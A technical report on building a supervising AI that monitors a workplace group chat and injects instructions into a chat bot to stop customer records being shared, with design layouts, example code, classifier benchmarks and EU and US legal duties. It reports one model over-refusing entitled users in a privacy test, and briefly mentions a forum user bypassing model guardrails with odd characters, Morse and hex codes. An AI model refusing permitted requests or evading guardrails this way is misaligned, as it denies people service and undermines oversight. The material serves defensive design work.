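# Live moderation of group chat by a supervising agent that instructs the chat bot

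## What a supervising agent does in a group chat

Live moderation by a supervising agent uses two AI models in a group chat. The bot talks with the human participants. The supervisor reads the conversation live and looks for breaches of the chat's rules, but posts nothing. When it finds a breach or expects one, it adds an instruction to the text the bot reads, and the bot's next reply should follow that instruction.

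In *Building complex guardrails*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ziqizhang proposed almost this design for a bot serving two employees on a company project. The bot would follow their conversation and notice when they needed something from the company's knowledge base, such as the staff handbook or the steps for setting up an Azure account. It would also keep them from unwanted discussion, such as sharing customer information. The builder knew of guardrails, the automatic checks that developers place around a model, but thought this case was harder because it required constant monitoring of a chat rather than stopping one bad message. The builder planned to have a "moderator" agent tell the main bot something like "your user said X, they should not do Y. Reply accordingly", and asked whether this would work.

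One person replied that they had got past the guardrails of various models with strange characters, Morse code and hex codes, and had concluded that a model with a prompt is not enough of a defence. They recommended a language identifier that lets through only chosen languages, a list of forbidden keywords, a detector for odd character sequences and a moderation classifier (a small model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable). They also advised writing rules into the bot's prompt and having people try to break the system. This advice is sensible, and the warning also applies to the supervisor, which is itself a model with a prompt. But the recommended tools inspect one message at a time, and the reply doesn't explain how to watch a conversation over many messages or whether one agent can steer another by adding to its prompt.

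The word "supervisor" has a better-known meaning in software for AI agents. Hall (2026), in *How to implement the supervisor pattern for voice AI*, uses it for a central coordinator that hands pieces of work to specialists, collects their results and decides what happens next. Other frameworks call this an orchestrator with workers. Hall's supervisor runs the conversation and speaks in it, whereas the supervisor of a group chat stays silent and delegates nothing. The group chat supervisor is closer to the observer in *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, LiveKit's guide to using its voice-agent software, which covers conversations with one caller at a time.

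### Ana, Ben and the customer records

Two invented colleagues, Ana and Ben, are planning to move their company's customer database to a new system. A bot in their chat answers questions from the staff handbook. The company forbids participants from posting customer records in the chat, or any part of a record that identifies a customer. In the version below, no supervisor is running, and the bot's prompt covers only the handbook.

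1. Ana writes that the customer database moves on Friday and asks the bot for the handbook's migration steps.
2. The bot lists them: export, trial import, final import, comparison of row counts.
3. Ben reports that last night's trial import rejected 40 rows, all from the old billing system, and that the dates in them look odd.
4. Ana asks the bot which date format the handbook requires.
5. The bot answers that it is year, month, day, and adds that an example of a rejected row would help to find the fault.
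6. Ben writes that he has the error file open and that showing the rows would be quicker than describing them.
7. Ana replies that whatever is quickest suits her, as she has a meeting at eleven.
8. Ben asks the bot whether it could find the fault if he took out the card numbers and pasted the rest.
9. The bot answers that it could, and that a few rows would be enough.
10. Ben pastes three rows with customers' names, email addresses and dates of birth.

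Only message 10 breaks the rule. Message 3 is an ordinary report of a technical problem, and message 6, read alone, is an ordinary office message. By message 8 Ben has a plan, which he seems to think is careful because the card numbers will be removed. The bot contributed to the problem by asking for a row in message 5 and accepting Ben's offer in message 9. Someone who read messages 5 to 8 together would see that the chat was heading toward a breach of the rule.

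A supervisor could help here only by changing the bot's reply in message 9. If an instruction about customer data reached the bot after message 6 or message 8, the bot could ask Ben to invent a row with the same date format, which would work just as well for finding the fault.

### What the bot reads before it replies

The supervisor can influence the bot because a chat model reads its whole context afresh for each reply. For this bot, the context consists of the operator's instructions, the messages so far and any handbook pages that a search has turned up. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the full history with every request, although an option in beta lets Anthropic keep the conversation for a short time so that the application sends only what is new. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each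 request as independent. OpenAI can store the earlier turns for a developer, but it still bills all of them as input each time.

So the bot writes message 9 from messages 1 to 8 and anything else the application has put in the context. An instruction the supervisor adds before message 9 can shape that reply and every later one while it stays in the context. It does not change message 5, which Ben has already read.

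Each message in the context also carries a role, a label that the application sets to mark the message's source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models ought to behave, lists five:

| Role | Source of the message |
|---|---|
| system | OpenAI itself |
| developer | whoever built the application |
| user | end users, and any data the application wants to supply |
| assistant | the model's own earlier replies |
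| tool | the output of programs, such as a handbook search |

When messages conflict, their roles determine which one the model should follow. System messages outrank developer messages, and developer messages outrank user messages; assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one supersedes the earlier. Anthropic's interface calls the operator's own instructions "system", and some of its recent models accept such a message partway through a conversation. With both companies' models, the operator can mark text as its own, and the model is supposed to rank that text above anything Ana or Ben writes. This report calls such text a "system message", whichever label the provider uses. Models are trained to follow this ranking but may not always do so, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

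Ana and Ben have no roles of their own in this scheme. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated workplaces and found that the interfaces offered no distinct roles for several end users, so it put everyone's words in the single user role, with a name attached to each message. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and describes one way this can go wrong, in which an assistant may mistake a bystander's words for its main user's.

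The bot identifies Ben only by the name in front of his message. The application has to add that label and stop Ben from typing "Ana:" in the middle of his own message. The label's exact style may matter less. Yang and colleagues tried the word "says", a colon and XML tags, and results on their access-control task were stable across all three. The builder's proposed wording, "your user said X", needs to change because when two people share the user role, the bot cannot tell from it which of them to address.

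### Three simpler arrangements

A builder could just write the customer-data rule into the bot's own prompt. This takes almost no effort and doesn't require a second model. The rule is also in context for every reply, so it can't arrive too late, and a capable bot with the rule might well have turned down Ben's offer in message 9. This may be enough for one short rule and a short chat.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of how well models follow such a rule over time. In one test, a model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, while simulated colleagues ask for it for up to ten rounds. Only some of them have permission, and some of the others falsely claim to have it or pressure the model. A privacy score measures how well the model withholds the information from people without permission, and a utility score measures how well it serves the rest. GLM-5.3, a model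 with openly released weights, scored 98.1 out of 100 on privacy and 92.9 on utility, which is a good result for rules in a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, because it protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

That decline is the best argument for a second reader, although the test only resembles Ana and Ben's case. It measures what the model reveals, whereas the bot in their chat has to notice what a participant is about to reveal. The effect of having other people present was also hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points between its first and last response when several people were talking to it, and by 6.6 points when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2's score didn't fall in the group, but it fell by 28.2 points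 when the model faced the attacker alone. A bot that has passed its tests with one user may therefore do better or worse in a group.

LiveKit gives another reason for taking rules out of the bot's prompt. It says that when one model has to both hold a natural conversation and enforce compliance, complex rules make it slower and worse at conversation. LiveKit sells software for the alternative and offers no measurements. In a test by Yang and colleagues in which users gave conflicting instructions, adding rules to the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. A register of who held what authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised accuracy by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and lowered it by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for two other models were small enough to be chance.

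The forum reply mostly referred to a filter on each message. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* describes a filter that checks input and keeps harmful content from reaching the model. The checks in OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* also sort single requests, for example separating an acceptable question about dog breeds from an unwanted one about horses. Filters work best on message 10, because an email address has a recognisable format that a simple pattern can find quickly and with the same result every time. If the chat platform allows it, a filter can also hold the message before Ana sees it, which no instruction to the bot can do. Many platforms allow something similar. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) notes that Twitch, Reddit, Telegram and Discord routinely use bots to scan and moderate content in real time, while encryption rules this out on WhatsApp.

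The same filter would pass messages 1 to 9 because none of them contains anything it would match. Filtering can also remove text that the bot needs. Yang and colleagues tried deleting the requests of all but the highest-ranking users before the model saw them. GPT-4o-mini became 15.3 points more accurate, but Qwen3-30B did not improve and may have become less accurate.

The third alternative is to let one model do both jobs, reading every message and deciding when to speak. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) studies such a facilitator in text discussions among three people. It can step in without being addressed, whereas other designs speak only when someone mentions them or at fixed intervals. A single model can also respond faster. If it notices the drift at message 6, it can say so in message 7, whereas a supervisor has to instruct the bot and wait for the bot's next turn.

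However, a model that reads every message to decide whether to talk processes many messages it never replies to. *GroupGPT* (Shen and Shen, 2026) separates the decision to step in from the writing of the reply, and reports using up to three times fewer tokens (the word fragments in which providers meter text) than the systems it was compared with. Its assistant steps in to help, not to enforce rules, so the figure supports dividing the work but is little evidence about catching breaches. Separation also helps with moderation in particular, because if one model does both jobs and Ben persuades it that rows without card numbers are harmless, he has persuaded the moderator as well. A separate supervisor reads the same messages and could fall for the same argument, but it has only one question to answer and doesn't have to keep the conversation pleasant.

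These arrangements are easy to combine. In Ana and Ben's chat, the rule in the prompt adds almost no overhead, and a filter is the right tool for message 10. A supervisor's extra model calls are justified only for messages 5 to 8, where the problem comes from the sequence of messages. A builder whose rules concern single messages, such as a ban on swearing, has little reason to add a supervisor.

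### What the supervisor cannot reach

The supervisor can steer only the bot, and it cannot unsend what Ana or Ben has posted. Once message 10 is in the chat, the customers' details are on Ana's screen and in the platform's stored history, and they will be in the bot's context at its next reply unless the application removes them. The supervisor can still instruct the bot not to repeat the names and to ask Ben to delete the message.

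The power to delete a member's post belongs to the chat platform. *VIRENA* (2026), a platform for research on online discussion, has such powers built in. A moderator there can flag a post, delete it or put a warning on the author's screen, and can ban the author after a set number of violations. These actions affect the post or its author directly and don't depend on what a bot says next. Where software lacks such powers, or the operator does not trust it with them, a human has to act. *Creating Group Rules with AI* showed its participants a design in which the chatbot reports a violation to the group's administrator and asks how they want to respond.

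Even a well-timed reply is only a request, and Ben may read it and paste the rows anyway. It is uncertain how much a bot's messages influence a group. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which facilitation by a language model did not reliably improve group performance, and warns that users' satisfaction can be a poor guide to results. Following a rule is different from performing well as a group, and a plain warning about customer data may well work better than general facilitation. But a company that cannot tolerate a single leaked record needs a way to hold Ben's message back before anyone else can read it, rather than relying on him to comply.

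## Writing the rules, the permitted responses and the notice to participants

The rule "Do not share customer data" is usually clear enough for Ana and Ben, but a supervisor needs more detail to reach a verdict. The builder has to specify whose data counts, whether a customer number identifies anyone, and whether Ben breaks the rule by offering to paste the rows or only by pasting them. Otherwise, the verdict will depend on the model's interpretation, which may change from one evaluation to the next.

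OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write rules for a model that classifies text against a written policy. It recommends four parts: an instruction that sets the task and the form of the answer, definitions of the main terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and four to six short examples close to the line. It warns that words such as "generally" and "usually" cause false alarms, and it recommends stating which rule wins when two conflict. A group chat needs a few more entries, because several people speak and a problem can spread over many messages. The customer-data rule could look like this:

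| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | A participant posts a customer record, or any part of one that identifies a customer. |
| Definitions | A customer is anyone with a current or past account. A detail identifies a customer if a colleague with access to the database could find the person with it, as with a name, email address, phone number or customer number. |
| Evidence | The exact words, the message number and the sender. Talking about customer data is not evidence of posting it. |
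| Exceptions | Invented rows. Column names, row counts and error codes. A customer's name alone, where colleagues need it to discuss their work. |
| One message or several | One message is enough for a breach. A warning requires a plan to post real records, which may emerge over several messages. |
| Severity | 1: a plan to post records, but no breach yet. 2: identifying details of one customer. 3: details of several customers, or any password or payment data. |
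| Unclear cases | The verdict is "unclear" and a named person reviews it. |

Ben's count of 40 rejected rows in message 3 falls under an exception. His plan in message 8 is severity 1, and the three rows in message 10 are severity 3. The rule has to separate planning from posting because a ban on attempting something and a ban on completing it can produce different verdicts on the same failed attempt, as Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGuard*.

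The rule also covers only participants. A second rule could forbid the bot from asking for customer records or agreeing to receive them. The bot's request in message 5 would then break the rules before Ben had proposed anything.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose Ben deletes the name and email address from a row and pastes the rest, a customer number and an impossible date of birth. A filter that searches for email addresses would pass the message. But Ana can look up the number in the database and see whose row it is, so the message is a breach of severity 2 under the definition above. Without the number, the row would be much safer and just as useful for finding the fault.

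In the other case, Ana writes that Ms Lindqvist has rung again and asks whether her import is fixed. The condition, read strictly, forbids this because a name is part of a record and identifies a customer. A supervisor that enforced this reading would interrupt ordinary work several times a day, so the table makes an exception for a name alone. If Ana adds Ms Lindqvist's date of birth, the exception no longer applies. The company has to decide whether to allow a name alone, because the phrase "customer data" doesn't specify it. Both cases belong in the rule as examples, with their verdicts.

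A supervisor given only this rule may pass other things the company would object to, such as a colleague's salary. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a model of this kind, acknowledges that the model may still label risks outside the supplied policy "safe".

### Models that read the rules as text

Older moderation models come with a fixed list of harms, such as hate speech and violence, which may not cover customer records. A policy-following classifier instead takes the rules as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in two sizes in October 2025, works this way. The application puts the rules in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then gives its verdict in the form they prescribe, which may be a single digit, a category, or a short record with rule numbers, confidence and a reason.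 The builder can change a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

The recommended length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, although OpenAI reports reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Each additional policy in the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. Builders can adapt ready-made policies for some subjects, such as those on teenagers' safety in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), but a company will normally have to supply its own confidentiality rule.

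These classifiers make many mistakes when the rules are long. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations between a user and a model with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked models to name every rule broken. It also tested models on one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy attached. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

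| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules rewritten in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The scoring is strict because each conversation broke about six rules and a single error made the whole result count as wrong. Scores should be much higher for a chat with three rules. The increase from 2.0 to 42.3 is still large, and it suggests writing each exception directly under the rule it modifies and checking the rules separately, even though this takes more model calls.

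With independent rules, models often made the error of matching a keyword without accounting for who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. With exceptions, they often relied on one phrase and missed the context that ruled the exception out. If Ben writes "don't worry, it's only test data" above three real rows, a model may well accept the exception for invented rows. The rule should therefore require more evidence for an exception than the participant's own word.

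Newer and smaller models have narrowed the gap in some tests. The largest AdaGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 89.5% of cases correctly on the test set that Feng and colleagues built. It raised few false alarms but missed about 18% of violations. GPT-5.2, a general model, missed only 6%, but about three in ten of its alarms were false. On DynaBench, a test from another group, GPT-5.2 scored 83.1% and AdaGuard 76.8%. The AdaGuard work mostly concerns the actions of AI agents, and none of these figures comes from group chat, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model without testing it on one's own rules.

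*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model small enough to check a text against a custom policy in about 33 milliseconds. The model can also read images. Its false alarms came mainly from harmless documents and forms, which can resemble private data. This is a likely problem for Ana and Ben, who might share a screenshot of an empty customer form.

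A company with a great deal of labelled material can instead train a classifier on it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Few companies will have that many examples of colleagues about to paste customer records into a chat.

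### Rules as executable logic

The alternative is to translate rules into code. In *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues built a moderator that does this for the chat platform Discord. When someone writes from a new region, one language model lists the laws that apply there and another turns them into statements in the style of Prolog, a programming language for logic. Each statement links a label, or a combination of two, to a jurisdiction and a law. In the California rules, for example, an extremist symbol or a symbolic threat may be legal on its own, but the two together are not. A third model labels each message, and a rule engine checks whether the labels match a statement. If they do, the system deletes the message and posts an explanation that names the law.

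The test used 24 posts that were punishable under EU rules on hate speech, 134 that were toxic but legal, and 134 harmless messages. The system caught all 24, but its precision was 0.143, so only one in seven of the messages it flagged as illegal actually was. The published figures imply that it flagged all the toxic but legal posts and about ten of the harmless ones. Fillies and colleagues intended the system to be somewhat overcautious because it is meant to protect children. The result also shows that a rule engine, although it applies its statements exactly, can't correct a wrong label or a statement that is too broad.

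For the customer-data rule, a mix of model and code seems best. A model answers narrow questions, such as whether a message contains a detail that identifies someone and whether that person is a customer. A few lines of ordinary code then apply the exceptions and set the severity the same way every time. This spares the model some of the work that Zhang and colleagues found it does badly, although it still has to judge whether Ben's rows are invented.

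Many systems also use checks that need little compute to decide when to call a larger model. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), a post by the online game platform, describes specialised filters that pass a message to a very large model only when their result is uncertain. The company reports that this cut missed cases of people sharing or requesting personal information by a factor of 20. The method works less well when a problem builds up slowly over messages that look harmless.

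### Responses from a log entry to a human

The builder should list in advance the permitted responses to a verdict at each level of severity. How sure the supervisor must be before it acts is a separate decision. The table lists the responses roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Response | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Log the verdict | Gives staff material for correcting the rule later | Anything in the current chat |
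| Advise the bot silently | The bot's next reply, including a request for data it should not have made | A message already posted, or a chat in which the bot has no turn coming |
| Have the bot speak to the group | Everyone's understanding of the rule | Ben's embarrassment in front of Ana, especially if the verdict is wrong |
| Have the bot write privately to one person | That person's plan, with little embarrassment | The plans of others, who never see the message |
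| Hold or rewrite a human message | Exposure of the data to other participants | The interruption, or a meaning lost in the rewriting |
| Call a human | Cases that need judgement or powers the software lacks | Whatever people read before the human arrived |

The supervisor's log should contain the message number and the rule, with the customers' details masked. If the supervisor copies Ben's three rows into the log as evidence, the company will have those details in one more place.

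Silent advice to the bot is probably enough for Ben's plan in message 8, and it embarrasses nobody. Once he has posted real rows, the bot needs to tell the group not to copy them while someone deletes the message.

Roblox offers the clearest example of intervening in messages that people write. In March 2026 it began rewriting profanity in its game chat instead of replacing it with hash marks, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed, and the sender also learns what was not allowed. The message still counts as a violation, so a player who keeps swearing faces the usual penalties. Roblox limited rewriting to profanity at launch and admits that it won't always get the wording right.

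The evidence that such feedback changes behaviour is modest. In the company's own experiments, warnings and time-outs together reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties arising from abuse reports by 6%. Those experiments took place before the rewriting began, so they don't measure its effect.

Profanity is easy to remove because the sentence usually means the same without it. In a customer record, the equivalent would be masking the identifying details. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model made for this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, it detects eight categories of data, including names, addresses and passwords, but struggles with text in languages other than English and doesn't guarantee anonymisation that satisfies the law. If such a filter processed message 10 before Ana saw it, it could remove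 the names and email addresses and leave the dates, which are all the bot needs. A builder would have to test whether it recognises the company's customer numbers, and an unusual date of birth might still identify someone.

Passing the conversation to a person is at the top of the scale. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist for virtual agents* describes a system that monitors customers' phone calls with AI agents and shows staff only the calls that meet set criteria, such as negative sentiment. A member of staff, whom Google calls the supervisor, can follow a flagged call and press a button that transfers the customer to a human agent. In the setup guide, the company prepares the transfer, including the phone number and the words the customer will hear, before it turns on the monitoring.

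Ana and Ben's company needs the same preparation, although there is no call to transfer. The person it names should be able to delete messages, see enough of the conversation to judge it, and know who can say whether the incident is a personal data breach. Under EU law, a company may have only 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities.

### The legal minimum for monitoring

In the European Union, software that reads colleagues' messages processes their personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 6 requires a legal basis. Consent is a weak basis at work, because Ben can hardly refuse his employer. A company would more often rely on its legitimate interest in protecting customer data. It must weigh that interest against the participants' privacy and monitor no more than it needs. Article 13 requires the company to tell participants who is responsible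 for the data, why it collects the data and on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights participants have. The recipients may include the company that runs the model.

Systematic monitoring of staff often requires a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. Article 88 lets member states add their own rules for employment. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

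Advance notice has already mattered in a court case about workplace chat. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an employee's Yahoo Messenger messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

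Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act ties emotion recognition to biometric data such as a face or voice, so the ban probably doesn't cover a supervisor that calls Ben's typed messages "frustrated", but it would cover one that draws the same conclusion from his voice. The customer-data rule doesn't require the supervisor to infer emotions from either source.

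Annex III of the Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A supervisor that only advises the bot is arguably outside this category, but one that compiles a record of Ben's breaches for his manager is much more likely to be inside it. His employer would then have to inform workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them. The new date for the workplace systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The GDPR's duties apply in the meantime.

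In the United States, claims tend to arise under wiretapping laws. Federal law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act can require consent from everyone, and it allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to companies that used Google's customer-service AI sued Google under that act. A federal court refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough at that stage, whether or not it did so. The court did not find Google liable, but its ruling means that a company whose supervisor runs on an outside provider's model should get every participant's consent before the first message and bar the provider by contract from using the text for itself. State laws differ, so a local lawyer should check the arrangement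 before launch.

### Whether participants should know that the bot is being instructed

A notice that software reads the chat doesn't tell people that the software also instructs the bot. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, which covers the bot, but it contains nothing specific about a second model that instructs it. A company might therefore think a general notice of monitoring is enough.

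There is a good case for going further. Ana and Ben may treat the bot as a neutral colleague who knows the handbook, and if it suddenly declines to look at a row, they should be able to understand why. If they discover the arrangement by accident, they may stop trusting the bot even on unrelated questions, such as date formats. Disclosure may also mean the supervisor has to intervene less often, since people who know that a rule is active have a reason to think before they paste.

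The objections to notifying participants are mainly about how much detail to give. A participant who can read the instructions learns what the limits are and can look for ways around them. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about publishing training examples, which could help an adversary infer the boundaries of a category. Constant announcements would also clutter the chat, and false ones would do harm. If the Discord moderator had announced its verdicts in the test described above, six of every seven accusations of illegality would have been wrong.

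These objections don't justify hiding the arrangement itself. The company can disclose that the supervisor exists, what it looks for and that it instructs the bot, while keeping the text of individual instructions out of the chat. If Ben asks whether the bot is acting on instructions, it should not deny it. A notice at the top of the chat could read:

> An AI bot takes part in this chat. A second AI system reads all messages to protect customer data. It can instruct the bot and alert the data protection team. We keep its alerts for 30 days. The linked page gives our legal basis, the companies that receive the data, your rights and a contact person.

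The company has to adjust this text to match what the system does. If the supervisor can also hold messages or report people to their managers, the notice must include that.

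## Connecting the supervisor to the bot

The two models communicate only through the application that runs the chat. It passes messages to the supervisor, receives its verdict and puts any instruction into the bot's context. How much harm the supervisor can prevent depends mostly on whether the bot waits for the verdict before it replies.

In the parallel layout, it doesn't wait:

1. Ben posts message 8, in which he offers to paste the rows without card numbers.
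2. The application calls the bot and the supervisor at the same time.
3. The bot posts message 9 and accepts the offer.
4. The supervisor returns its verdict, and the application adds an instruction to the bot's context.
5. The bot follows the instruction in its next reply, by which time Ben has pasted the rows.

A group chat leaves more time than this suggests, because the bot doesn't answer every message. It stays silent after messages 6 and 7, so a verdict on message 6 only has to arrive before Ben posts message 8. On a phone call with one caller, the agent usually answers every turn, so a verdict on a turn will often arrive too late to affect the answer.

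A gate before the reply makes the bot wait:

1. Ben posts message 8, and Ana can read it at once.
2. The application calls the supervisor and holds the bot back.
3. The supervisor returns its verdict, and the application adds an instruction if one is needed.
4. The bot writes message 9 with that instruction in its context.

A review of the draft is also a gate, but the supervisor reads what the bot has written:

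1. Ben posts message 8.
2. The bot drafts a reply that nobody else can see.
3. The supervisor reads the draft together with the recent messages.
4. The application posts the draft, or discards it and has the bot write another with an instruction added.

The table assumes that the supervisor recognises the problem.

| Harm | Parallel layout | Gate before the reply | Review of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
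| The bot accepts Ben's offer in message 9 | Prevents it only if a verdict on an earlier message arrives in time | Prevents it if the bot follows the instruction | Prevents it |
| The bot repeats customers' names from message 10 | May come too late for the first reply | Can remove the names before the bot reads them | Keeps the reply out of the chat |
| The bot uses a tool wrongly, for example by emailing the rows to someone | May come too late | Can stop the bot before it starts | Comes too late if the bot used the tool while drafting |
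| Ana reads the rows in message 10 | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it unless the platform also holds Ben's message | Cannot prevent it |

Both gates delay every reply they check by at least one model call, and both need a rule for what happens when the supervisor doesn't answer.

### Gates in existing software

A builder can make either kind of gate with existing tools. LiveKit's *Pipeline nodes and hooks* describes a function that runs after a user's turn and before the agent's reply. The function can add text to the agent's context, edit the user's message or cancel the reply. Added text lasts for one turn unless the developer saves it, but an edited message stays edited. After message 10, the application could use this function to remove the names and email addresses from the bot's copy.

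LiveKit's *LLM-Powered Content Filter* is a short example of draft review for a voice agent. The code collects the main model's output until a sentence ends, then asks a second model whether the sentence is appropriate. The agent speaks the sentence if it is appropriate, and otherwise says "Content filtered." and stops.

The example's only rule forbids any mention of strawberries, which a model can check from a single sentence. Message 9 is harder to check because the bot's remark that a few rows would be enough looks harmless to a reviewer that hasn't read Ben's question. A reviewer in a group chat therefore needs the recent messages as well as the draft, and it should approve the whole reply before anyone sees the start of it. The code also approves a sentence unless the second model's answer contains the word "inappropriate", which a builder should not copy because an empty answer then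 counts as approval.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, "parallel" has a different meaning. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input check starts alongside the agent by default. If the check finds a problem, the software raises an error and halts the run, so the verdict can stop the current reply instead of shaping the next one. By then the agent may already have used tokens or run tools. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and running both at once when speed matters more. Separate checks on tools can reject a call before it runs, which fills the gap that draft review leaves in the table.

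Halting the run is a crude response to Ben's offer. To have the bot ask for an invented row, the application must catch the error and start a new reply with an instruction. OpenAI's software for live voice sessions comes closer to doing this automatically. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a check that reads the transcript of the agent's reply every 100 characters and can cut the reply off. Speech is slower than text generation, so the cut often comes before the listener hears the offending part. OpenAI's published code for these sessions then passes the model a "policy hint" to explain the problem and correct its behaviour. If the developer hasn't written a hint, the model receives only the name of the check.

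Checking what the user says before a live voice agent replies takes more work. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* states that these agents support only output checks, so the developer has to switch off automatic replies, inspect the input and then request a reply.

Gates need testing even when the code looks simple. One example in *Guardrails* is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks everything else instead. Testing one message that should pass and one that should be blocked would reveal the mistake. *Guardrails and human review* has the condition the right way round.

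### LiveKit's observer, step by step

The guide to the background observer, which LiveKit dates to 16 April 2026, includes working code for a parallel layout. Its example is a telephone helpline for a ride-sharing company. An agent talks to one caller while the observer watches for physical danger, threats, fraud, and reports of discrimination or harassment by a driver. LiveKit connects them as follows:

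1. The software transcribes the caller's words and adds them to the chat history, which triggers an event. The agent's replies trigger the same event, but the observer ignores them.
2. The observer stores the caller's words and starts an evaluation in the background. The agent answers the caller as usual.
3. The evaluation sends the caller's last ten turns to GPT-4.1. The agent runs on the smaller and faster GPT-4.1 mini. Both models are old now, but the division still makes sense because nobody is waiting for the observer. LiveKit advises using the smallest model that reliably detects the violations in question.
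4. The evaluating model returns JSON, a structured text format, with "true" or "false" for each of the five categories and a field for details. If the model has put other text around the JSON, the code tries to extract it.
5. For each category marked "true", the observer copies the active agent's context, adds a system message and replaces the old context with the copy. The agent's context is read-only, so the observer can't edit it directly.
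6. The agent reads the instruction when it next replies. Its own prompt tells it to act on policy alerts before continuing.
7. The observer records the category and does not inject an instruction for it again during that call.

The observer runs only one evaluation at a time. If the caller speaks during an evaluation, the observer sets a flag, and when the evaluation ends it starts one more on the latest turns. This prevents a fast talker from causing a pile of overlapping model calls with conflicting verdicts. In simplified form, the code works like this:

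```
on new message m:
    if m is from the bot: return
    add m to history
    start evaluate() in the background

evaluate():
    if running:
        run_again = true
        return
    running = true
    run_again = false
    try:
        window = last 10 messages in history
        verdict = ask_evaluator(window)
        for each category marked true in verdict:
            if category is not in already_injected:
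                context = copy of active_bot.context
                add the instruction for category to context
                active_bot.context = context
                add category to already_injected
    finally:
        running = false
        if run_again: start evaluate() in the background
```

The observer copies the context after the verdict arrives. If it copied the context before the evaluation, it could overwrite messages that arrived while the evaluation was running.

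The follow-up can miss messages in a busy group, although LiveKit claims that the flag ensures no content is skipped. The claim is nearly always true for one caller, but if eleven group messages arrived during one slow evaluation, the follow-up would read the last ten and miss the oldest. To prevent this, the application can store the number of the last message it evaluated and start the next window at or before the message that follows.

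The full code also has a small bug. If no agent is active when the verdict arrives, the observer logs a warning and injects nothing, but it still records the category as injected, so the agent never receives that instruction. The application should record an injection only after it has updated the context.

A builder can save money by evaluating less often. LiveKit says another of its examples evaluates after every third user turn. In Ana and Ben's chat, the supervisor would then evaluate after messages 4 and 8, and its verdict on Ben's plan would probably arrive after message 9. Evaluating every turn gives the supervisor an earlier chance, at message 6.

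### Adapting the observer to several speakers

The published observer labels every line "caller". If it did this with Ana and Ben, the supervisor couldn't tell who had proposed to paste the rows. Each message needs a record like the following, which uses message 8 as an example:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID and version | 8, version 1 | Links later edits and deletions to the message |
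| Sender ID and name | U207, Ben | Identifies Ben even if he changes his display name |
| Sender type | Participant | Distinguishes people from the bot |
| Chat and thread | Migration chat, main thread | Keeps separate conversations apart |
| Reply to | Message 5 | Shows what a short answer refers to |
| People with access | Ana, Ben | Shows who would see a customer record |
| Text | Ben's words | Provides the evidence for a verdict |

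The application should take everything except the text from the platform's own data, where participants can't forge it.

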